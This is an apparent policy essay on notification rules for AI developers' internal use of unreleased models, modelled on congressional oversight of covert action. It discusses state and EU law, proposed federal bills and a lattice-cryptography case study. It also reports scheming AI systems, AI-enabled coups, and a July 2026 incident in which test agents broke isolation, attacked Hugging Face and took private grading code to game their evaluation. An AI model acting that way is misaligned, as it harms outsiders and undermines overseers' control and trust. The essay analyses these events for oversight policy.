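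For now, it seems reasonable to believe that notifying Congress prevents some operations, probably those that officials themselves consider marginal. It seems much less likely to prevent operations that a President badly wants.

### The Congress elected in 2026

Cooperation between the agencies and Congress has recently been poor. The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Republican Congress provided little scrutiny in the first two years of President Trump's second term. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, cut her agency's staff by about 40 percent in 2025. Her office also revoked the security clearances of current and former officials, and information-sharing broke down among the agencies and with Congress. The administration fired at least two people who had worked on an assessment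 that contradicted its policy on Venezuela.

Congressional committees depend on analysts to tell them whether the reasons in a covert action finding are true. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, says there is evidence of analysts hesitating to write about controversial topics. In June 2026 he spoke of "bipartisan outrage" at reported cuts to the intelligence agencies (Martin, 2026, *Rep. Himes says reported intelligence agency cuts spark 'bipartisan outrage'*).

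Democrats won both chambers on November 3 (Curlee (2026), *After Good Faith*), and Himes will chair the House committee from January 2027. He told Reuters that the committee would investigate retaliatory firings, the administration's relationships with contractors, and American covert efforts overseas. Senate Democrats will control confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies (DiMolfetta (2026), *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy*), which lets them bargain for documents.

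A change of party won't necessarily produce stricter oversight. The surveillance authority that Congress created in 2008 expired in June 2026. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some Democrats want to help the administration renew it through the annual defense bill before the new Congress, which would probably reform it, takes office. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the government is unlawfully concealing a court's criticism of how it has used that authority.

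Himes has not said which covert efforts his committee will examine. Venezuela is an obvious candidate, since the committee is entitled to ask for the finding's legal basis and any notice of the strike on the dock. It could also find out who in Congress heard about that strike beforehand and whether anyone objected.

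## Undisclosed use of AI inside its developers, and what must be reported now

The intelligence committees have a legal right to hear about covert action, but public officials have much weaker rights to hear how a company uses a powerful AI system it has not released. California's law on the subject took effect in January 2026, New York's is due to follow in January 2027, and it is disputed whether the European Union's law covers such use.

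Researchers call it internal deployment when a developer uses an AI system within its own organization, whether or not it ever offers the system to customers.

### How developers use their own systems

Once a new model works well enough, the company that trained it can let its staff use it. Engineers have it write software, and researchers have it design experiments, analyze results and help train the next model. Executives may ask it for advice on strategy. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028.

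Employees may use a version with fewer restrictions than the public gets. Developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

An AI developer's employees can have a model for months before anyone else does. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites company documents indicating that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before their release in 2026, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5.

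The leading developers now have stronger models than any they have released. In October 2026 the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof behind her paper with Josh Alman refuting two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are. In November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that another internal model had found. Outsiders know about these abilities because the company chose to publish the results, but they can't run the models to look for others.

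### What a few insiders could gain

Officials can learn a good deal about a released model without asking the company that made it, because users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. They don't have these sources for a model that the company uses only internally.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies have growing reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that can automate AI research will improve its models faster, and those models will speed up the research further. Releasing a model would help competitors catch up.

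Suppose a company's internal model can do a year of research in a month, and only a few executives and engineers know about it. They could use it to extend the company's lead, find flaws in other organizations' software or plan a lobbying campaign. Competitors and governments would not prepare for this because they would not know the model existed. Stix and colleagues warn that such an advantage could grow undetected until it disrupted democratic institutions.

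They also worry about "scheming" systems, which secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. If a company unknowingly used such a system to build its successors, the system could gain access to more and more of the company's computers and perhaps shape the successors.

The argument about power is still mostly a forecast. Developers need revenue from customers, several of them are close competitors, and employees talk. These pressures make it hard to hide a large advantage for years, but they offer less protection against an advantage that matters within months. A secret model is also worth stealing, and Kwon and Casper point out that competing companies have a reason to skimp on the security that would protect it.

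### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI would score the test.

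On July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

The incident is a borderline case of internal deployment because OpenAI was testing these agents rather than using them for its own work. It still shows that a system can harm outsiders when no customer is using it. A rule that applies only when a company releases a product would not address such harm.

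### What California and New York require

The table lists the main duties that bear on internal use.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Nearly the same, for models with a connection to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
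| Regular content | Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Notice that a model has met the threshold; a high-level safety framework |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | Quarterly | Quarterly | Two weeks for the notice |
| Serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
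| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes it as a pared-back successor to a bill he had vetoed the year before. Under the law, "catastrophic risk" means roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

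A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages such risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must also review its assessments before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally".

The quarterly summaries are confidential. The statute lets a company use "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the state in writing. It requires a summary of any assessment the company has made, so a company that made few assessments would have little to report. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that the state Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties and can seek them if a company violates its own published framework.

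A company counts as a large developer only if its annual revenue is at least $500 million, so the largest fine for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably worry these companies more.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
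- death or injury that results from losing control of a model, or from unauthorized access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

If nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, only the last of these is likely to apply. OpenAI could argue that using an unauthorized message board is not deception. The state could reply that the agents evaded their isolation in a test of hacking, not of deceit. It is uncomfortable that the duty to report is unclear for an attack involving 700 agents.

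New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions as California's law, because the governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to that law. It usefully adds a requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. California has no such register, so it has to work out for itself which companies its law covers. Unlike New York's act, California's law protects some employees who report dangers.

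### Whether European law covers internal use

The AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it applies to a model that a company uses only internally. Its duties for general-purpose models, the broad kind behind chatbots, apply to models "placed on the market", so a company that has sold nothing might seem to owe nothing. Pistillo treats the question as open but describes several routes to coverage:

- The Act covers an AI system that a provider supplies "for own use in the Union". A model connected to tools for the company's staff is arguably such a system.
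- Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
- Supplying a model for use "in the course of a commercial activity" counts as making it available on the market, even if nobody pays. Pistillo argues that this can include the provider's own business, partly because an EU regulation on deforestation defines the same phrase that way.

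A company could invoke two exclusions in the EU AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim that this second exclusion covers a model that helps design its successor.

Kwon and Casper reply that Article 2(8) covers only activity before a system enters use, and that speeding up the development of commercial models is product research. This seems the better reading, because a model that also writes the company's ordinary software can hardly have research as its "sole purpose".

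Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and the most capable internal models would almost certainly be among them. A recital guides interpretation and can't create a duty by itself, so a court might still disagree.

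The companies' best defense may be where they use a model. If only employees in San Francisco use it, that is hard to call "own use in the Union". But the Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU, which might include code that the model writes for a European product. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how regulators will interpret "in the Union".

Even if the Act applies, officials may not learn much about a particular model. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk and calls for assessment throughout a model's life. But it requires the detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents for a purely internal system. Yet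 if internal use counts as placing a model on the market under Recital 97, the detailed report should be due too.

### What the rules miss

The state laws depend heavily on the word "extensively", which neither defines. It could refer to how many employees use a model, how many hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. A model may go from an experiment to an everyday tool over several months, with no single day on which the company decides to deploy it.

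Companies also change their internal models faster than they report on them. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February with new training and new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, but the company can treat each change as too small to disclose. Under the European code, a company should do a new assessment when the old safety case has been "materially undermined", but the company judges when that has happened.

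Officials have no independent way to check the reports they receive. Both states ask for summaries, not the underlying test results. California's whistleblower protections help somewhat, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who noticed something alarming might not qualify.

A system is hard to regulate if nobody outside its developer knows about it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a system without complying applies only when the system leaves the developer's custody, so a company that released nothing could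 ignore the department for years.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as performing work the company relies on or running with reduced safeguards. This fits the risk well, but officials would again depend on the company's description. Officials could instead base duties on whether the total computing power used to run a model internally passes a set limit. That would be easier to check but would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Kwon and Casper also suggest requiring companies to keep logs that inspectors can examine. Banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already show regulators confidential information, so trade secrets are more a reason to handle disclosures carefully than to withhold them.

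Stix and colleagues propose that companies give staff different levels of access to internal AI systems according to need, possibly with security clearances for the most capable systems. Before using a model internally, a company would write a "system card" describing its abilities, test results and safeguards. The company would share the card and more detailed safety documents only with cleared employees and relevant government agencies. An internal team would monitor use, and a separate board would oversee decisions about it. Companies would also plan with governments for emergencies.

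These recommendations are addressed to the companies. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return for openness. That may persuade companies that need both, but a company that valued secrecy more could refuse.

### Federal bills that would override the states

Congress could override the state duties before anyone learns how well they work. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

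Senate negotiators had a different draft by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state laws. If the blocking power covered only releases, it would not apply to a model the developer did not plan to release.

Neither draft seems to have become law by early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal those laws. California's duties therefore still appear to apply.

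### The government's own use of AI

Intelligence agencies also use AI in secret, and the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would make them report some uses in advance. Under section 705 of the bill, in the text from U.S. Congress, the Director of National Intelligence would send the intelligence committees a classified report on every "novel use" that any agency was considering for the coming year. A use would be novel if it met any of these conditions:

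- it involved an AI capability that was not yet in the agency's inventory of AI uses;
- it would break a restriction in that inventory;
- it was "high-impact" under executive branch policy.

Each report would have to describe the proposed use, its risks and advantages, the safeguards, the tests already done and those still needed, and any expected increase in cost. The first would be due 90 days after the bill became law and the rest every 180 days, until the section expired in October 2032.

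This schedule leaves a gap. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, reports would be due on April 1 and September 28. An agency that thought of a new use in May and began it in June would not have to tell the committees beforehand, and it might not have to mention the use in September either, because by then it would no longer be "considering" it. The section sets no penalty and doesn't require anyone's approval.

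Section 705 also covers only what the intelligence agencies do with AI. Another part of the bill would have the National Security Agency share threat intelligence with AI developers for three years, but section 705 wouldn't require those developers to report what they are doing with their own models.

In August the bill was on the Senate calendar, awaiting a vote. The House committee's version would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

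The bill may well become law as part of the annual defense act, as the previous year's intelligence act did. The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still described the Senate's version as passed only by a committee. Section 705 does not appear to have become law by early December, and negotiators could still change or drop it.

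## Could a notification rule modelled on covert action govern internal AI deployment?

A President can start a covert action without Congress's consent, but he must sign a finding and tell a few legislators. A similar rule for internal deployment would let an AI developer keep using an unreleased model if a named person signed an authorization for that use and a few outsiders knew about it. California's law and New York's forthcoming one require quarterly risk summaries from large developers, but these can arrive long after a company has started using a model. Several writers have proposed stricter duties for governments that use AI, and parts of those proposals would suit companies.

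### The nearest proposals

*Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) follows the covert action statute most closely. Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser at the National Security Council, would bar agencies from using a high-risk AI tool until the President signed an "AI Determination". High-risk tools would include those that could start an armed conflict on their own and those that lead directly to decisions to detain people. The Determination would describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it, and state that its use is lawful, that national security requires it and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The President would notify certain committees soon after signing and keep them informed of failures and significant changes. If this took too much of the President's time, Cabinet officials could sign instead.

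Deeks favors procedural rules because people agree on them more easily than on what AI may do, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of a talk in March 2026. LawAI, a research institute, would go further and require the executive branch to get Congress's approval before using AI in areas Congress designates. That would give legislators a veto, which they don't have over covert action.

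Neither proposal covers a company's use of its own model. If the CIA hired a developer to help with a covert action, the existing statute would apply, but the finding might not mention the developer, because the U.S. Code's duty to disclose third parties doesn't extend to government contractors.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring a government to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon, meaning one that can attack without a person approving each attack. The notice would describe the targets and the foreseeable side effects, and would confirm that officials had weighed whether the harm was proportionate. Officials can easily write an empty notice, so the oversight body could also question the weapon's reviewers in closed session. Malik and colleagues think reviewers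 would struggle to keep a false story consistent through several rounds of questions, but know of no direct test of this in secret oversight.

The paper also examines whether six national bodies could lawfully receive such a notice. Most have some access to classified material, but the laws that grant that access often exclude particular operations.

| Country | Body | What Malik and colleagues found about particular operations |
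|---|---|---|
| Australia | Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes past, current and proposed operations |
| Britain | Intelligence and Security Committee | It may consider an operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is not ongoing |
| France | Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | The law excludes ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
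| Germany | Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Its remit does not cover the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to classified briefings |
| United States | Intelligence committees | They can receive notice of covert action, but that law does not cover traditional military activities |

Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the American committees, could receive the notice today. They had three copies of a language model classify the bodies separately, and all three found that exactly one could. That is weak support, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. The reading of British law may also be too strict, since the statute separately lets the British committee consider operational information that the agencies volunteer. But a committee that depends on volunteered information can't count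 on getting any, so the broader point holds.

Malik and colleagues would build on the arrangement in Canada, which is not one of the six. A Canadian minister may block the parliamentary committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if a review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Their proposal would add a duty to send the committee the authorization at the start.

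Their account of American law contains two mistakes. The President can limit notice to the Gang of Eight for as long as he likes by renewing the restriction every 180 days, but they write that the full intelligence committees must be "fully informed" within a bounded period. They also write that one quarterly briefing covers all the military's offensive cyber operations, overlooking section 395 of Title 10, which requires written notice of sensitive operations within 48 hours. The second mistake makes their reform look harder than it is, because Congress could count section 395's 48 hours from when officials authorize an operation. For covert action, though, their rule would be weaker than the present one. If officials authorized an attack at noon on Monday and launched it that evening, a notice on Thursday morning would meet the 72-hour deadline, whereas section 3093 normally requires notice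 before the attack.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, want stricter notice for a different reason. They worry that another government might attack first if it expects the United States to use powerful AI to threaten its survival. To reassure other governments, Congress could replace "a timely fashion" with a fixed period, stop the President from renewing Gang of Eight restrictions, and extend notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action might amount to a use of force.

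Patell and Guest also misstate the statute when they write that the President must notify the committees within 48 hours of approving a covert action. The 48-hour limit applies to putting an oral decision into writing. The error doesn't weaken their proposal, because a fixed deadline for late notice would fill a gap. A bigger problem is that the notices are secret, so a foreign government can read the statute but can't see whether a President is obeying it. Patell and Guest accept that no single measure would be enough.

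*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the danger within a country. Anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems could replace those people, particularly if the systems were loyal to one leader or if only a small group had access to the most powerful ones. Among other measures, the paper recommends that developers share information about their systems' capabilities with several independent parties and that legislatures build technical expertise.

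### A rule for companies, part by part

The table sets out one possible rule. It uses "determination" for the signed document, following Deeks, and marks terms as "new" if they appear in none of these proposals.

| Part | Covert action | Internal AI deployment | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The President | The developer's chief executive, or the President if an agency uses the model | Deeks for the President; the rest is new |
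| Trigger | Secret government action to influence conditions abroad | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, once the company has used a set amount of computing to run it or lets it change code, training or security settings without human approval | Training threshold from state law; the rest is new |
| Contents | Objective, agencies, third parties | Abilities, test results, safeguards, users and purposes; a statement that the use is lawful and worth the risk | Stix and colleagues; Deeks |
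| Recipients | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight | A joint committee of Congress and a technical agency, simultaneously | Deeks for the committee; simultaneous notice is new |
| Timing | Normally before the action | Before the model passes the trigger; within 72 hours afterwards in an emergency | Period from Malik and colleagues; the rest is new |
| Significant change | The President weighs six factors | Listed events require notice within 72 hours | Partly from the European code of practice |
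| Retroactive approval | Barred, except for written confirmation of urgent oral decisions | Barred, with the same exception | New for companies |
| Domestic politics | Banned | Banned for agencies; companies must disclose it | Deeks for agencies; the rest is new |
| Enforcement | No spending without a finding | No computing power without a determination | New |

The chief executive should sign the determination because he can stop a project that everyone else at the company wants. Proposals for covert action reach the President with any dissents. A determination could likewise include any objections from the company's safety staff, so that its recipients would know what to ask about.

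A spending ban like the one on covert action would be a poor way to enforce the rule, because a developer spends its own money. But its engineers have to allocate computers to each internal model. If it were illegal for them to do so without a determination, several people below the chief executive would have a reason to insist on one.

A fixed list of significant changes would work better than factors that a company weighs for itself. As Kwon and Casper explain, the European code already treats giving a model access to more tools, or using more computing to run it, as reasons to update a company's report on it. The list could add the removal of a safeguard, access for a new group of users, and any discovery that could plausibly cause serious harm outside the company. Without that last item, a company that reported a model in March might not have to report in May that the model had found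 a way to break into banks.

The ban on influencing domestic politics is the hardest part to copy. Deeks would forbid government uses of AI that are intended to influence American politics or have "a high likelihood" of doing so. This is stricter than section 3093(f), which covers only intended influence, and would stop an agency from aiming a fake video at foreigners when Americans were very likely to see it. But companies, unlike the CIA, may lawfully lobby and argue in public. A flat ban would stop a developer from using its model to draft a letter to a senator, and would probably violate the First Amendment. A narrower rule would require the company to disclose whether it was using an unreleased model to influence elections, legislation or public opinion. This would address the fear that a few executives might run a persuasion campaign with tools nobody else knew existed.

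### What the argument assumes

The case for such a rule rests on five premises:

1. Some secrecy about internal models is legitimate.
2. People take more care over a decision they have to sign.
3. A few informed outsiders can do something useful.
4. The law can define what triggers the duty.
5. The people who receive the notice are independent of those who give it.

The first premise is easy to accept. If a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, publishing it before anyone can repair it would help attackers. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Few people would want them to post the methods online. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies had reported the weaknesses to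 the government and consulted officials on "what to disclose and when".

The same example raises the objection about leaks. A file describing the strongest model at every company would interest foreign spies and competitors. The notices should therefore leave out model weights and methods, and the recipients could keep a record of who had read them, as the President must for findings. Each determination could also include a plan for responding to a leak, which section 3093(h) already requires for covert action. Such secrets can last. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that developers and the Trump administration had been discussing the danger to encryption since the summer and that the secret held for months. But officials planning the Angola operation in 1975 were careful partly because they expected leaks, so a system that never leaked might deter less.

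The second premise is plausible, though the history of findings offers only moderate support for it. Reagan reportedly said that he had signed one finding without reading it. Company law may offer a better precedent. Since 2002 the chief executives of public companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and knowingly signing a false certification is a crime. Findings carry no similar penalty. A penalty for knowingly signing a false determination would give an executive more reason to read it and would encourage the staff who prepared it to write down their doubts.

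The third premise is weaker for companies than for the CIA. The intelligence committees can cut the budget of a covert action they dislike, but no committee controls a private developer's money. A committee can hold a hearing, issue a subpoena or draft a new law, but all of these take time. Without a further power, the people notified could do very little, so the technical agency should be able to order a short pause, perhaps 14 days, while it asks questions. Only a court should be able to extend the pause. This goes beyond the covert action model, in which the people notified can't delay the action.

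They would also have to understand what they were reading, which Senator Rockefeller had difficulty doing with the NSA's surveillance program. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's later book, Patel (2025) doubts that legislators and their staffs have the expertise to judge information about AI systems. Deeks's answer, in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, is a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff. That seems a minimum. The staff should include people who have trained large models. They should also be able to question the company's engineers, as Malik and colleagues suggest for cyber weapons, because a hearing with only the company's lawyers would reveal much less.

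### Defining the trigger

Patel's more basic objection is that notification rules are designed for separate, identifiable actions, such as a raid, whereas an AI system may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to choose which decisions or incidents to hear about.

Companies would also have a reason to describe internal use as research, much as the Pentagon has described secret work as preparation for a military operation. At an AI developer, that label would often be accurate, since a model that helps design its successor is doing research. But that is also one of the uses that worry people most, so exempting research would defeat much of the rule's purpose. The covert action statute takes research into account, since one of its six factors for identifying a significant undertaking is whether the activity needs expanded authorities, including those "relating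 to research, development, or operations".

The trigger should depend on things that a company can't change by renaming them. Suppose the law requires a determination before a developer uses 10²⁵ computing operations to run a model internally. If the developer makes 20 versions for different teams and each uses 10²⁴ operations, every version stays below the limit, but together they use twice that amount. The limit should therefore apply to all versions of a trained model combined. It should also apply to tests. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, so a rule that exempted testing would not have covered them.

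The second trigger, permission to change code, training or security settings without human approval, would cover some dangerous models that are too small to reach the computing limit. A company could evade this trigger by having an employee approve every change without reviewing it, but inspectors could detect this if the logs showed one employee approving 4,000 changes in an afternoon.

Malik and colleagues identify another loophole. If a duty begins only when officials make an internal assessment, they can avoid the duty by never making one. They propose attaching the duty to the authorization itself, but even that might fail at a company where nobody formally authorizes internal use. A trigger based on the amount of computing avoids this problem, because the company passes the limit whether or not anyone has made a decision.

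### The legal position of private companies

A finding limits what the President may do with public agencies and money. A private company doesn't need the government's permission to use its own software, so Congress would have to impose a duty to notify by statute. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, which deals with industrial supplies for national defense. The order made developers of the largest models report their training activities and safety tests to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so a rule meant to last should come from Congress.

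*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the lawsuits that AI regulation might provoke, concludes that a rule requiring government approval may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away. Requiring only notice largely avoids that problem, but the proposed power to order a pause does not, so a company should be able to challenge a pause quickly before a judge.

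A developer might also argue that requiring a determination is compelled speech. Companies already have to give regulators much factual information in confidence, and a description of a model's abilities and users seems similar. The statement that the benefits are worth the risks is more open to challenge because it is an opinion. Congress could instead require a list of the risks the company has identified and what it has done about each. This change would sacrifice little, since no chief executive is likely to sign a statement that the risks outweigh the benefits.

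### When the government is the danger

The fifth premise fails if the notices go only to the executive branch, whose officials may want to misuse the models. A President planning to manipulate an election would benefit from a confidential list of the country's most capable systems and the people who run them.

Much of the reporting on the encryption weaknesses describes an arrangement of this kind. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Constantin (2026) adds in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* that, according to VandeHei, the administration rejected or pulled back several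 unreleased models under what Axios called "a secret regulatory regime".

The pause may well have been wise, and the companies deserve some credit for speaking up, but no statute required the companies to tell a congressional committee. The NSA has to keep the intelligence committees informed of its own intelligence activities, but it could argue that reviewing a company's model isn't one. Secret control over which models a company may use could also let an administration help a friendly developer or hurt an unfriendly one.

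The simplest fix is for companies to send each notice directly to Congress when they send it to the agency. The joint committee's senior members from both parties should receive it, so that a President whose party controls Congress cannot keep the other party from knowing. If the agency then blocks or pauses a model, it should have to give the committee its reasons within a few days. The Canadian law already requires ministers who block a review to give their reasons.

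If an agency wanted to use an unreleased model itself, Deeks's rule would apply and the President would have to sign a determination. A President bent on seizing power would presumably ignore the rule, just as the White House staff ignored the law on findings when it armed the contras. The rule would help mainly by giving other people grounds to refuse. An engineer asked to connect a model to a government system could ask for the determination, and if there were none, the engineer would know the request was unlawful. Patell and Guest point out that leaders' intentions may change once overwhelming power comes within reach, which is a reason to create the duty before then, even if the current government seems trustworthy.

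### The lattice cryptography results

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models produced the results. The most important paper described a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the attack was separate from the weaknesses in current cryptography (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

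Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the American government on November 16. The timeline below applies the proposed rule. Its first two dates are invented, and the others are real.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the rule would require |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 (invented) | Researchers' use of the model is about to pass the computing limit | A signed determination beforehand, describing the model's mathematical ability |
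| November 2 (invented) | Anthropic's researchers conclude that the attack is probably correct | Notice of a significant change by November 5 |
| November 16 | Anthropic shares drafts with cryptographers and the government | Nothing more, if the earlier notice described the plan for review |
| November 28 | *The Guardian* reports that AI developers hold significant cryptographic findings | Nothing automatic; the committee can ask Anthropic whether the report concerns its results |
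| November 30 | Anthropic publishes the papers | Nothing more |

Whether the November 5 notice would have been due is debatable. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a panel of cryptographers that formed that week, found that against the standards as people use them, the new attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The panel estimated that the new attack would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. A company that knew this could reasonably say that the discovery threatened nobody.

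But the researchers might not have known that on November 2. The attack matters because the computation it requires grows much more slowly than experts had expected when the standards are scaled up in a certain way, and the panel thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon. If the duty covers only discoveries that are already dangerous, the company has to finish its analysis, which could take weeks, before telling anyone. A duty to report discoveries that could "plausibly" cause serious harm would have required a short notice at the start and a correction when the news turned out to be good. That seems a small burden for a result about encryption standards that the government itself has chosen.

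The notice could fit on two pages. It would name the affected standards, give a first estimate of the computing resources the attack needs, list who knew about it and explain how Anthropic planned to have it checked. The notice would be more useful if it also included what CIRG asks AI developers to share, which is what their models tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each. Anthropic said it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and three of its four papers strengthened confidence in a less efficient kind of lattice cryptography. A committee that heard only about the successful attack might have pressed agencies to delay their move to the new standards, a delay the panel advises against.

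The rule would have changed little in this case, because Anthropic consulted outside experts and the government two weeks before publication without any such law. Legislators would have heard earlier, and would have known since September that the company had a model capable of original work in cryptography. The September determination is probably the more useful of the two documents. The models that found the weaknesses in current encryption would also have required determinations in the summer, if they had passed the limit. The two companies say they will not publish exactly when they discovered those weaknesses. Under the rule, the joint committee would have had a dated notice of each discovery and could have asked the administration about its response well before the public warning on December 2.
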